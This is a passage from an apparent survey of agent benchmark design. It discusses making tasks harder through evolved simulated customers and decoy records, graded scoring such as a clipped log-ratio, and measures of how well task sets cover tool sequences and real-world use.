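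Developers can also add events that require a decision. *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives several examples. In one, an order lookup times out and then returns an unverified record, so the agent has to retry and verify. In another, the agent is denied network access and has to install software from an offline copy. Each addition makes the task harder for a known reason. The post recommends that a scripted solution still score 100%, which guards against impossible tasks. It also recommends that a strong model score below 40%, which is a target for difficulty rather than for separation between models.

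### How TASTE makes a conversation harder

Interaction difficulty can increase while the procedure stays the same. TASTE generates an easy base task with a cooperative customer. It then "evolves" the task in three steps, each using a language model.

1. **Choosing a strategy.** The model looks at each write in the reference solution and picks tricks from a catalogue that could lead an agent into a wrong write. The customer might give a wrong value, misstate a fact that is in the database, demand something the policy forbids, or withhold information until asked.
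2. **Adding decoy records.** The model creates records that resemble the correct ones but have a disqualifying detail, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. TASTE adds them to the starting database without changing the existing records.
3. **Rewriting the user.** The model writes a new instruction for the simulated user that puts the tricks and decoys to use.

The reference solution keeps the same calls and arguments. The prompt for the third step requires the customer to give in eventually and explicitly accept the correct value before the agent proceeds, so that the solution's target stays reachable. The verifier agent then attempts the evolved task. If the task keeps failing this check, TASTE tries a milder rewrite without decoys, and if that also fails, it keeps the base task.

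Keren and colleagues tested two agents on evolved airline and retail tasks. Success rates were 36–55% lower than on the base tasks when Gemini 3 evolved the tasks, and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did. They chose Gemini 3 because its tasks were harder, which is risky because a model can also lower success rates by writing instructions that no longer lead to the target. Their manual review of the 15 tasks that no agent solved is somewhat reassuring, but it would miss tasks that agents pass only when the simulated user happens to cooperate.

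### Airline task 1 before and after

In the first airline example Keren and colleagues give, the customer is Liam Cohen, a Gold member. The reference solution has ten calls, three of them writes.

| Write | Base instruction | Evolved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change the San Francisco–New York flight | Gives the reservation number, the date, and the flights HAT500 and HAT600 | Gives the date, the cabin and a stop in Chicago, but no flight numbers |
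| Add bags to the Los Angeles–Seattle reservation | Asks to add two bags | Asks "about" adding two bags and whether there is a charge |
| Send a certificate for the delay | Asks for $50 | Demands $150, claiming that three people were delayed |

In the evolved version, Cohen also has a second New York booking, to Newark instead of JFK, and insists on paying with a Mastercard that isn't in the profile. Neither trick changes the correct outcome. Cohen accepts the Visa card if the agent insists that the Mastercard isn't on file. The Newark booking is a weak trap, since Cohen stops the agent if it tries to change that booking.

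The other changes make the target less certain. The flight change has one correct outcome only if the database contains a single one-stop connection through Chicago on June 5. A simulated user who asks about the bags and learns they are free may never request them, and the run would then fail.

The certificate is the clearest problem. Evolution keeps the reference arguments, so the correct amount is still $50. A careful agent can check the claim about three passengers against the reservation and offer the lower amount. But the instruction doesn't have the user accept $50, although TASTE's own prompt requires such an acceptance. If the simulated user keeps refusing, the agent could reasonably send no certificate. The telecom example avoids this problem because its customer, who wrongly claims to have paid a bill, is instructed to accept the correction once the agent shows the records.

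The evolved airline instruction therefore doesn't determine a single final state by itself. An agent can still reach the target, and probably will if the simulated user concedes. But two equally careful runs could end in different states because the user improvised differently. The verifier can miss this problem because its hints may include the flight numbers or the $50.

### Lower scores with narrower gaps

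Keren and colleagues report that scores on τ^c-Bench are much lower and present this as a way to differentiate leading models. To allow a check of this claim, the table uses their results to give the percentage-point gap between the best and worst agents in each setting. Six agents ran with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated user, and five with GPT-5.2.

| Domain and simulated user | Original tasks (corrected) | τ^c-Bench |
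|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 23 | 51 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 32 |
| Telecom, Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 45 |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 46 | 46 |
| Retail, GPT-5.2 | 31 | 22 |
| Telecom, GPT-5.2 | 66 | 30 |

The distance grew in one setting, stayed the same in one and shrank in four. The new tasks leave more room for future models. With GPT-5.2 as the user, the best telecom score fell from 94% to 61%, so a better agent could now lead by up to 39 points instead of six. But the top two agents are tied on the new telecom tasks, after being 14 points apart on the old ones.

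The strongest evidence for evolving tasks comes from the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the user. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 72% on the original tasks. On the evolved tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, a gap of about three standard errors even in an unpaired comparison.

The new airline ranking depends more on which model plays the customer, though. GPT-5.2 scores 15 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash when Gemini 3 Flash plays the customer, but 22 points lower when GPT-5.2 does. On the original tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with either model as the customer.

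Keren and colleagues also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, with no simulated user. Four agents scored 84–86% on the base tasks and 50–60% on the hardened ones. With 50 tasks and one run each, the ten-point range on the hardened tasks is about one standard error, so these scores don't reliably rank the four agents either.

Making tasks harder can also remove most of the separation between models. *DetourBench* (2026) tested four models on 40 problems, each with and without a sentence pointing to a useful view of the records. The view was available in both versions. Deleting the sentence lowered success by an average of 41 points, although the procedure and correct answer stayed the same. Scores ranged from 69% to 98% with the sentence and from 37% to 42% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 opened the view in 77% of its runs with the sentence and in 2% without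 it. Without the hint, most runs failed at the same point, so the models' other differences mattered less.

### Difficult users and patience

Simulated users are often more cooperative than real customers, which is one reason to make them harder. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for conversation tactics that make an agent fail, using up to 20 trial conversations per task. The search penalised simulated users who stopped pursuing their goal or never supplied the necessary information. On 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, pass^4 fell from 32% to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 30% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

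Simulated users hand-written to be difficult produced valid conversations less often. With GPT-5.4 nano as the retail agent, 86% of conversations with the standard user were valid on the first attempt, compared with 50% for a user who went off on tangents and 46% for an emotional one. Sharma and colleagues discarded and reran the invalid conversations. A benchmark without this filter would count many failures caused by the simulated user against the agent.

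This method is good at finding weaknesses but poorly suited to ranking agents, because each agent faces tactics tuned against it and so in effect takes a different test. A fixed set of difficult users would give every agent the same test, but it might not challenge the strongest agent, since tactics tuned on GPT-5.4 nano or Gemini 3.8 Flash had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is also debatable which ability these users test. The most common tactic on τ-bench, present in 34% of the tuned prompts, was to withhold a constraint, an identifier or a later goal until some point in the conversation. TASTE's catalogue also includes withholding, explicitly to test an agent's "patience and robustness". Customer service does involve asking for missing details and staying firm when a customer repeats a false claim. But an agent that understands the policy and the tools can still fail because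 it gives in on the third repetition, so a single success rate combines patience with skill at the task itself.

Developers could at least label tasks by both sources of difficulty. *ARGUS* (2026) counts the conditional behaviours in each retail customer's goal and the writes the task requires, then adds the two counts into one complexity score. Reporting success against each count separately would better show where an agent struggles.

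### Pass/fail scores stop at the reference solution

Replacing tasks also makes progress harder to track. Dong and colleagues, who re-scored the ALE-Bench contests, examined 57 model cards for flagship models from seven labs. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those for the same lab's previous flagship.

Much saturation arguably comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. A pass/fail checker compares a run with a reference, such as an expert's solution or a required speed, and gives no extra credit for exceeding it. A program that runs ten times faster than the expert's gets the same score as one that only just matches it, so the benchmark can't distinguish agents that exceed the reference by different amounts.

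ALE-Bench's continuous scores can be used to test this argument. Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in four ways and grouped the top ten of 145 models into statistical tiers. They also calculated a paired version of the saturation index, where 1 means a tie.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the top ten | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| Official contest score | 3 | 0.07 |
| Pass/fail against the median human | 1 | 1.00 |
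| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 1 | 0.93 |
| Graded credit, including above the median human | 3 | 0.03 |

Five models tied under the pass/fail rule, each passing 39 of the 40 problems, and nearly half of all runs beat the median human. The runs are the same in every row, so the tie comes from the scoring. Partial credit for weaker runs didn't break the tie, but credit for the margin above the median was enough on its own to restore all three tiers. Two of the tiers are robust, but the third is less certain because there are only 40 problems.

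Raising the bar works less well, and the contest-winner standard produced many zeros. Dong and colleagues also tuned a bar to separate the models released by the end of 2025, but the top ten of the 95 later models then formed a single tier. Setting a different bar for each problem didn't help. Giving each problem six bars, with more credit for each one a run cleared, separated the later top ten into three tiers. A graded score can separate agents across a wider range because it acts like many bars, each of which distinguishes only agents near its own level.

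### The clipped log-ratio

For a positive quantity J, such as a runtime or a contest score, Dong and colleagues propose the score

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is the reference result. G is 1 if the run passes a strict validity check and 0 otherwise, so a fast program with wrong output scores 0. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and no run can score more than 3.

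Suppose a database query takes 8 seconds at first and an expert's version takes 2. A correct version that takes 1 second has a log-ratio of log(1/8) / log(2/8) = 1.5. The pass/fail column uses the expert's time as the threshold.

| Runtime of a correct query | Pass/fail | Log-ratio | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Fail | −0.16 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | Fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | Pass | 1 | 1 |
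| 1 second | Pass | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 seconds | Pass | 3.16 | 3 |

The logarithm is the only continuous function that meets two requirements, apart from a scaling factor, which the reference fixes. The score must not depend on the unit, so only the ratio to the baseline can matter, and two successive improvements must earn the sum of their separate credits. In the example, every halving of the runtime is worth half a point until the clip applies. The second requirement is a value judgment that not everyone would accept. Someone waiting for the query may care a lot about going from 8 seconds to 4 and not at all about going from 0.2 to 0.1.

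The clip keeps one task from dominating the average. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, the expert's version is 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a clip, a program twice as fast as the original would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. A few tasks can also dominate a linear score. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of problems contributed 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% for the log-ratio.

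### Where graded credit doesn't help

ALE-Bench is the strongest case for graded credit among the five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues re-scored. On AlgoTune, which measures the speed of programs, graded credit raised the number of tiers only from two to three. SWE-fficiency had four tiers under both pass/fail scoring and graded credit. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, graded credit reduced the number of tiers from four to three because a few extreme results added noise. Few runs on MLE-bench beat the reference, so pass/fail scoring hid little information that graded credit could recover.

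Graded credit also requires a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues read the tests for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 18 calculate a quantity and compare it with a threshold. One of them times a database query, checks that it is fast enough, and then discards the time. They found no such quantity in samples of 20 tasks from τ²-bench, 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and 30 from OSWorld-Verified. With only 20 tasks sampled, the true share in τ²-bench could still be as high as about 15%, but the result makes sense because a booking with the right flight and the right card can't be any more correct.

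Even where a quantity exists, scoring by it may not improve the ranking much. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each, and recorded the quantities. Pass/fail results separated GPT-5.3 Codex from the other three models, which were tied. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all runs by the tied models passed, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two only 1.3 times. Over all 13 tasks, the quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The additional separation was borderline and disappeared when only passing runs counted.

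Tasks without a natural quantity to measure can still have a finer score based on the number of steps. *DetourBench* uses 25 tasks in environments small enough for a program to search every path and find the minimum number of actions. A successful run's score, called attainment, is that minimum divided by the number of actions the agent took. If the minimum is 12 and the agent took 15, attainment is 0.80. Five models solved eight of the tasks in every run, so pass/fail scoring couldn't rank them on those tasks, but their attainment differed by 0.07 to 0.19, three to nine times the variation between runs of the same model. Attainment depends only on the number of actions, so agents can take different routes. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises scores that compare a run with a single reference path because they penalise valid alternatives.

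Attainment measures efficiency rather than the ability to finish a task, and it ranked the five models differently than their success rates did. The minimum also assumes complete knowledge of the environment, so an agent that has to open two similar records to find the right one loses points for a sensible search. The exact calculation requires every action to have a predictable result. That rules out free conversation with a simulated user, so the calculation can't be applied to τ-bench as it stands.

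## Measuring coverage, by tool sequence and by real use

Harder tasks and graded scores can separate agents even if all of a benchmark's tasks follow the same few procedures, but the agents may rank differently on other procedures. Keren and colleagues therefore measure how much the tasks' tool sequences vary. Other researchers compare benchmarks with the work people do or the requests they make. A benchmark can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

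### What domain and tool counts leave out

Developers usually describe a benchmark's variety with counts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 customer-management tasks in nine business domains, with 36 capability tags. These counts describe the simulated businesses better than the tasks. Customer support has 125 tasks and sales only 18. Only 235 of the 555 tasks list more than one expected action. Tasks in different domains can also involve the same steps, such as looking up a customer, checking a record and updating it.

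τ^c-Bench shows the limits of counting more directly. It has the same three domains and the same tools as the original τ²-Bench tasks, so both counts are identical. But Keren and colleagues count only 20 distinct pairs of consecutive tools in the reference solutions of the original airline tasks, and 133 in those of the new ones. The airline in τ²-Bench has 14 tools, which can form 196 ordered pairs if a tool may follow itself. The original tasks therefore use 10% of the possible pairs and the new ones 68%. Some of the 196 would make little sense in any real request, so a benchmark doesn't need them all.

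### Three measures of variety

Keren and colleagues apply three measures from the study of text to gold tool sequences, treating tool names as words.

Weighted edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into another by inserting, deleting or replacing tools. They set the costs by hand:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace a tool with one of the same type and name prefix | 0.33 |
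| Replace a tool with one of the same type but a different prefix | 0.66 |
| Replace a tool with one of a different type | 1 |
| Insert or delete a tool | 1 |

A tool's type is either read or write, and generic tools such as the calculator count as reads. Its prefix is the part of its name before the first underscore, so `search_direct_flight` and `search_onestop_flight` share the prefix `search`. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average distance over all pairs of tasks.

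The type-token ratio is, in linguistics, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Here the units are stretches of n consecutive tools, or n-grams:

TTR = distinct n-grams / all n-gram occurrences.

A ratio of 1 means that no stretch ever recurs. The summary figure averages the ratios for n = 2 to 6.

Entropy measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. If p is the share of all calls that go to a given tool, then

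H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the tools. Entropy is zero if every call uses the same tool. It reaches its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tools, if all tools are equally common. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised value between 0 and 1.

Three short invented sequences show how the measures work:

- A: `get_user`, `get_reservation`, `cancel_reservation`
- B: `get_user`, `get_reservation`, `update_flights`
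- C: `search_flight`, `book_reservation`

Turning A into B means swapping one write tool for another with a different prefix, which gives a distance of 0.66. Turning A into C takes one deletion (1), swapping one read tool for another (0.66) and swapping one write tool for another (0.66), for a total of 2.32. B is also 2.32 from C, so the average distance across the three pairs is 1.77.

The sequences contain five pairs of consecutive tools. `get_user` followed by `get_reservation` occurs in both A and B, so only four pairs are distinct and the ratio is 4/5. For runs of three consecutive tools, the ratio is 2/2, even though A and B share two of their three steps.

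Two tools account for two calls each and four for one call each, which gives an entropy of 2.5 bits. The maximum for six tools is 2.58 bits, so the normalised value is 0.97. Entropy ignores order, so shuffling the tools within each sequence would not change it.

The edit distance depends partly on how programmers name their tools. If they renamed `cancel_reservation` to `update_status`, A and B would be only 0.33 apart, even though the tool would do the same thing.

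### The τ²-Bench tasks against τ^c-Bench

The table gives Keren and colleagues' results for the gold sequences of the corrected τ²-Bench tasks and of τ^c-Bench. Each cell shows the τ²-Bench figure first, then the τ^c-Bench figure.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Distinct sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
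| Average edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Distinct pairs of tools | 20 → 133 | 65 → 127 | 57 → 279 |
| Average type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Normalised entropy of single tools | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |

The paper highlights increases of up to 124% in edit distance, 111% in type-token ratio and 35% in entropy. All three come from the airline domain, where the original tasks were the most repetitive. In retail, the increases are 45%, 67% and 4%.

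Entropy is easier to interpret as a number of equally common tools, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. The original airline tasks have an entropy of 2.60 bits, equivalent to about six equally common tools. The new tasks have 3.50 bits, equivalent to about eleven.

The telecom entropy looks lower than it should because the table normalises it by the maximum for all 43 telecom tools, while the gold sequences contain only calls to the 21 write tools. With 21 tools as the basis, the normalised values would be about 0.88 and 0.99, so the new tasks use the write tools almost equally often.

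TASTE rejects duplicates when it samples sequences, so the increase in distinct sequences isn't independent evidence of variety. The results for pairs and longer stretches are more informative, because the sampler could have avoided duplicates with trivial variations.

### How length affects the measures

Part of the increase in edit distance comes from length alone. Writing sequences A, B and C twice in a row each would double all three distances without making the procedures any more different. The new airline sequences are four times as long as the originals, but the distance per call fell from 1.32 to 0.74. Distance per call also fell in retail, from 1.01 to 0.66, and in telecom, from 0.95 to 0.85.

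Dividing by average length also distorts the comparison, so this fall doesn't show that the new sequences are less varied. The distance between two sequences can't exceed the length of the longer one, so an average above 1 per call is possible only if the lengths are very unequal. The published ratios imply that about half of the original airline tasks have a gold sequence of one call or none. The distance between a one-call sequence and a ten-call sequence is at least nine, whatever tools they contain. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer sequence would be fairer, since every result would then lie between 0 and 1.

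In a smaller experiment that removed the length difference, Keren and colleagues had the model GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences directly from the policy, the tool definitions and the original sequences. They compared these with 100 samples of the same lengths from TASTE.

| | GPT-6 Luna | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 56 | 68 |
| Average edit distance | 3.34 | 3.51 |
| Average type-token ratio | 0.49 | 0.84 |
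| Normalised entropy | 0.904 | 0.865 |

At equal lengths, the edit distances differ by only 5%, and GPT-6 Luna has the higher entropy. It used the tools slightly more evenly but in more repetitive sequences, and only the type-token ratio shows this repetition clearly. The conclusion about which set is more varied could therefore depend on which measure is reported.

The experiment didn't test whether the sequences were plausible. A program that picked tools at random would do well on all three measures, although many of its sequences wouldn't match any sensible request. Keren and colleagues' definition of coverage requires common patterns of tool use as well as variety, but none of the three measures tests whether the sequences include those common patterns.

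Longer sequences also push the type-token ratio down, because the same pairs recur and fewer new ones remain. In retail, the ratio for pairs fell from 0.15 to 0.12 even though the number of distinct pairs nearly doubled, because the total number of pairs grew from about 430 to 1,100. The number of distinct pairs is a better guide there. In airline, the ratio for pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.26 even though the total grew fivefold, so the added variety is real.

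For long stretches, the ratio is usually close to 1 and hardly distinguishes near-duplicates from unrelated procedures. For example, two sequences of eleven calls might differ only in the sixth call, with no tool repeated in either. Every stretch of six tools includes that call, so the sequences have no such stretch in common and the ratio is 1, the highest possible, even though their edit distance is at most 1. In the new airline tasks, the ratios for stretches of five and six tools are 0.98 and 0.99, and these count as much towards the average as the ratio for pairs.

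### Calls that don't affect the score

Read calls don't affect the final state, but the coverage measures count every read call in the reference solution. The number of reads depends largely on who wrote the solution.

The reference solution for Mia Li's booking has only one call, so it contains no pairs of tools and adds nothing to the type-token ratio. If it also listed the searches that an agent needs to make first, measured coverage would rise with no change to the task. Some corrections in τ-Bench Verified only delete such steps, which lowers measured coverage even though the same runs still pass.

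TASTE starts from complete sequences, so its reference solutions contain many reads, some of them unnecessary. In one retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time after claiming to have closed it by accident. An agent can answer the second and third requests from its first lookup and still pass. The harder version of the task mentions the categories only once but keeps the same gold sequence, so the repeated calls still count towards coverage.

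The comparison is cleaner in telecom, where the gold sequences list only writes. The total number of pairs rose by a little over half, while the number of distinct pairs rose almost fivefold, from 57 to 279. This is the strongest evidence that TASTE increases variety in actions that change something.

Even there, some of the variety may have no practical effect. If a phone has two independent faults, an agent can repair them in either order and reach the same final state. Swapping the repairs creates new pairs of tools and an edit distance of up to 2, but many people would call it the same procedure. Sorting independent calls into a fixed order before measuring would remove these differences, but would first require establishing which calls are independent.

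Reads and their order matter more when the checker examines them. Banerjee and colleagues require particular calls in some tasks, and in 164 of their 555 tasks they also require an order. On those tasks, a sequence measure limited to the required calls would describe something that affects the score.

### The sequences of successful agents

Keren and colleagues partly address these problems by repeating the measurements on agents' actual runs. For each task, they use the successful run with the fewest tool calls across all agents and simulated users. If no run succeeded, they use the gold sequence.

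| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4.68 → 10.64 | 6.58 → 9.19 | 6.60 → 7.64 |
| Distinct sequences | 40 → 50 | 94 → 112 | 107 → 102 |
| Average edit distance | 5.20 → 8.34 | 4.18 → 6.70 | 6.63 → 7.05 |
| Distinct pairs of tools | 41 → 135 | 64 → 132 | 149 → 374 |
| Average type-token ratio | 0.43 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.77 |

On the original airline tasks, even the shortest successful runs averaged 4.68 calls, compared with 2.84 in the gold sequences. The gold sequences therefore understated the variety of these tasks, with 20 distinct pairs compared with 41 in the agents' runs. On the new retail tasks, the shortest successful runs were about one and a half calls shorter than the gold sequences, so agents could succeed without some of the listed calls.

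The main result still holds after the change. Distinct pairs more than triple in airline and roughly double in retail, and the type-token ratio rises in all three domains. The gain in edit distance falls from 124% to 60% in airline and from 27% to 6% in telecom. In retail it grows from 45% to 60%, and the distance per call now rises as well.

Keren and colleagues write that their tasks are more diverse on every metric, in every domain and by both methods. But the retail ratio for pairs fell, and the number of distinct telecom sequences fell slightly, from 107 to 102.

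On tasks that call for a refusal, choosing the shortest successful run may select one in which the agent refused without looking anything up. Hard tasks also have fewer successful runs, which tends to make the shortest one longer, so some of the extra length on τ^c-Bench could reflect difficulty. Averaging the measures over all successful runs, with equal weight for each task, would show how sensitive the comparison is to using only the shortest run.

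### Tasks as a sample of real work

A set of tasks can have highly varied tool sequences and still be unlike the work that people give to agents. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and recommend making that sample representative. This can be done by random sampling or by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each category.

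Of the benchmarks in the review, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. Convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easily available, was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. One example of the risk in the review is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on those questions may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

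The tasks in τ-bench raise the same concern because its developers invented the customers and requests. To sample representatively, developers must first decide what the tasks should represent. Employment statistics describe the work that people do for pay, while usage records describe what they already ask agents to do. *JobBench* (2026) instead selects the workflows that experts most want to delegate. These targets can differ considerably. For example, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that shopping is the most common use of its assistant Muse, but employment statistics don't count people shopping for themselves.

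### Benchmarks and occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. It uses O*NET, a government database of occupations and work activities. A language model assigned tasks from each benchmark to fields of work and skills, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

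Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills. The published figures for fields are all multiples of 1/23, so a field is apparently one of O*NET's 23 job families, not one of the hundreds of occupations within them. The benchmarks would then cover 13 families. This count is generous, because a single task is enough to cover a whole family.

Most of the benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% and 70% of the work in these fields as digital. The benchmarks mainly test getting information and working with computers, and test interacting with others very little. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' preference for work that is easy to describe in an instruction and easy to check.

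A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more fields or skills. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covers 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the skills, the highest shares among the 43 benchmarks. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, covers 8.7% of the fields and 12.2% of the skills. The WebShop figures are based on a sample of 300 tasks, which may have missed a few rare activities, but including the rest would hardly bring its coverage close to GDPval's.

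Wang and colleagues also distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task can belong to a field but omit most of what makes work in that field difficult. For example, 27.0% of the tasks require only one skill, while 32.6% require four or more. The number of skills is only a rough proxy for realism, but it shows that a task counted under "management" does not necessarily resemble a manager's work.

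### ShellBench: tasks from real requests

ShellBench, released in November 2026, derives its tasks from usage records. Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 anonymised requests from users of personal AI assistants who had agreed to share them for research. A program converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar requests. The researchers kept the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each, judged 233 groups coherent, and wrote a typical scenario for each of those.

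Developers turned these scenarios into 100 tasks, adding the files and applications that such a user might have. Ninety of the tasks use a language model as judge. In those 90, the median request has 43 words and the median workspace has 188 files. Each task needed approval from two people who reviewed the environment and two senior reviewers who examined the finished task.

Starting from common requests makes the tasks less likely to reflect only the developers' imagination. But keeping only the largest groups removes rare requests, including any that are important. The 100 tasks also count equally in the score, so a request made by a million people has no more weight than one made by far fewer. Outsiders can't check how well the tasks match the records, because privacy concerns prevent the release of the requests or their summary statistics.

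The requests are also more realistic than the situations in which the agent must carry them out. Most tasks include a complication, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or conflicting information (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The grouping used only the text of the requests, so it couldn't establish how often real users face these complications. An automated review also considered difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent's success rate on ShellBench is therefore not an estimate of the share of everyday requests it would complete.

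The three best models scored almost the same. Averaged across five harnesses, the software through which the models read files and act, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. One task shows how much the scores depend on what the developers chose to require. The agent has to pick a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agents didn't name the required files.

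In 77 of the 100 tasks, the user asks which files the agent used. Real users may rarely ask for this, and if so, many tasks add an uncommon demand to a common request. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth to first, though the top four had been only 0.2 points apart.

### Measuring the distance from real use

In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a benchmark matches recorded use. They use records of 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, a program for running agents. They sort these sessions and the benchmark's tasks into the same categories and compare the two distributions.

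The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P gives the share of each category in real use, Q its share in the benchmark, and M the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no category. Suppose half of real requests concern documents and half concern code, but a benchmark contains only code. M, the average of the two distributions, is then 25% documents and 75% code, and the divergence is about 0.31.

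| Benchmark | Divergence from the OpenClaw sessions |
|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 |
| WildClawBench | 0.283 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 |
| WebArena | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 |

RealClawBench has an advantage because Lv and colleagues built its 281 tasks from these sessions. They therefore repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions that they had not used to build any of the tasks. RealClawBench was still the closest, at 0.120, and WildClawBench was next, at 0.336.

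WebArena and OSWorld score 1.000 because their tasks fall outside categories drawn up for OpenClaw, whose users in this organisation mostly worked with files and code. These scores don't mean that the two benchmarks are unrealistic, and a different company's records could produce a different ranking.

When Lv and colleagues converted sessions into tasks, they could keep only requests they could reconstruct safely and check with a program. They therefore excluded requests that depend on taste or on private services they couldn't imitate. The released tasks still match the original sessions closely in task type, number of user turns, tools available and tool calls, but none of these measures would detect the loss of requests for good writing or tasteful design.

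### What each kind of coverage detects

A faithful sample of real requests may be very repetitive. If 60% of an airline's customers wanted to cancel a single reservation, about 60% of the sampled tasks would have similar tool sequences. The score would predict average performance well but provide little evidence about uncommon procedures, including some where mistakes could be serious. Sequence measures reveal this repetition but don't show whether it is a mistake. The 20 original airline tasks that repeat a procedure may reflect either what customers want or what was easy to write.

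Comparing a benchmark with real work reveals omissions that no sequence measure can. Every task in τ^c-Bench puts the agent in the job of a customer-service representative, so more than doubling the edit distance between airline tasks does not widen the range of occupations. A comparison with usage records could also show how rarely customers ask for the same product list three times, whereas the sequence measures count those requests as part of the procedure.

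Sequence measures also need tools whose names describe specific actions, such as `cancel_reservation` in τ-bench. RealClawBench gives agents six general tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for running shell commands. One shell command could install software and another could delete a folder, but both would appear in the sequence under the same name. For AppWorld, Keren and colleagues solved this problem by extracting the individual app calls from program code, but this works only if the commands have a structure that a program can recognise.

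Neither approach reliably distinguishes tasks that test different policy rules. One airline customer may want to change a basic economy flight, and another may want compensation that the policy doesn't allow. In both cases, the agent may look up the customer and the reservation and then refuse. The two tasks then have the same tool sequence and occupation, and they could also share a usage category such as "flight problems". To measure coverage of policy rules, developers would have to label each task with the rules that determine its outcome.

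Developers can include rare procedures and still estimate everyday performance. RealClawBench assigns tasks to common categories in proportion to their use and gives rare ones a minimum number. Lv and colleagues also define a score that weights each category's pass rate by the category's share of real use. Suppose 90% of requests are simple and 10% are complex, and a benchmark has 50 tasks of each kind. An agent that passes 80% of the simple tasks and 40% of the complex ones has an unweighted score of 60% and a weighted score of 76%. The weighted score is a better estimate of how often the agent would succeed in practice, and the 50 complex tasks still provide a usable measure of its performance on rarer work.

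The separate category scores can matter more than either average. On the customer-management tasks that Banerjee and colleagues assembled, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first of sixteen systems with 83.6%, and Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth with 78.7%. On customer support alone, Muse Glimmer 30B came first with 68.0%. That lead could be due to chance, since there were 125 support tasks and each system ran them once in this comparison. Even so, a company that needs only a support agent would learn more from those tasks than from the overall ranking.

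## Generating tasks from tool sequences to meet all three criteria

A developer who wants varied tool sequences can choose the sequences first and then write tasks to fit them. Keren and colleagues built TASTE on this idea, with three stages that each serve one or two of their criteria.

| Stage | Result | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2,000 candidate tool sequences per domain | Validity, coverage |
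| Clustering | One representative sequence for each future task | Coverage |
| Generation and evolution | Complete tasks that have passed checks | Validity, difficulty |

### Where a task starts

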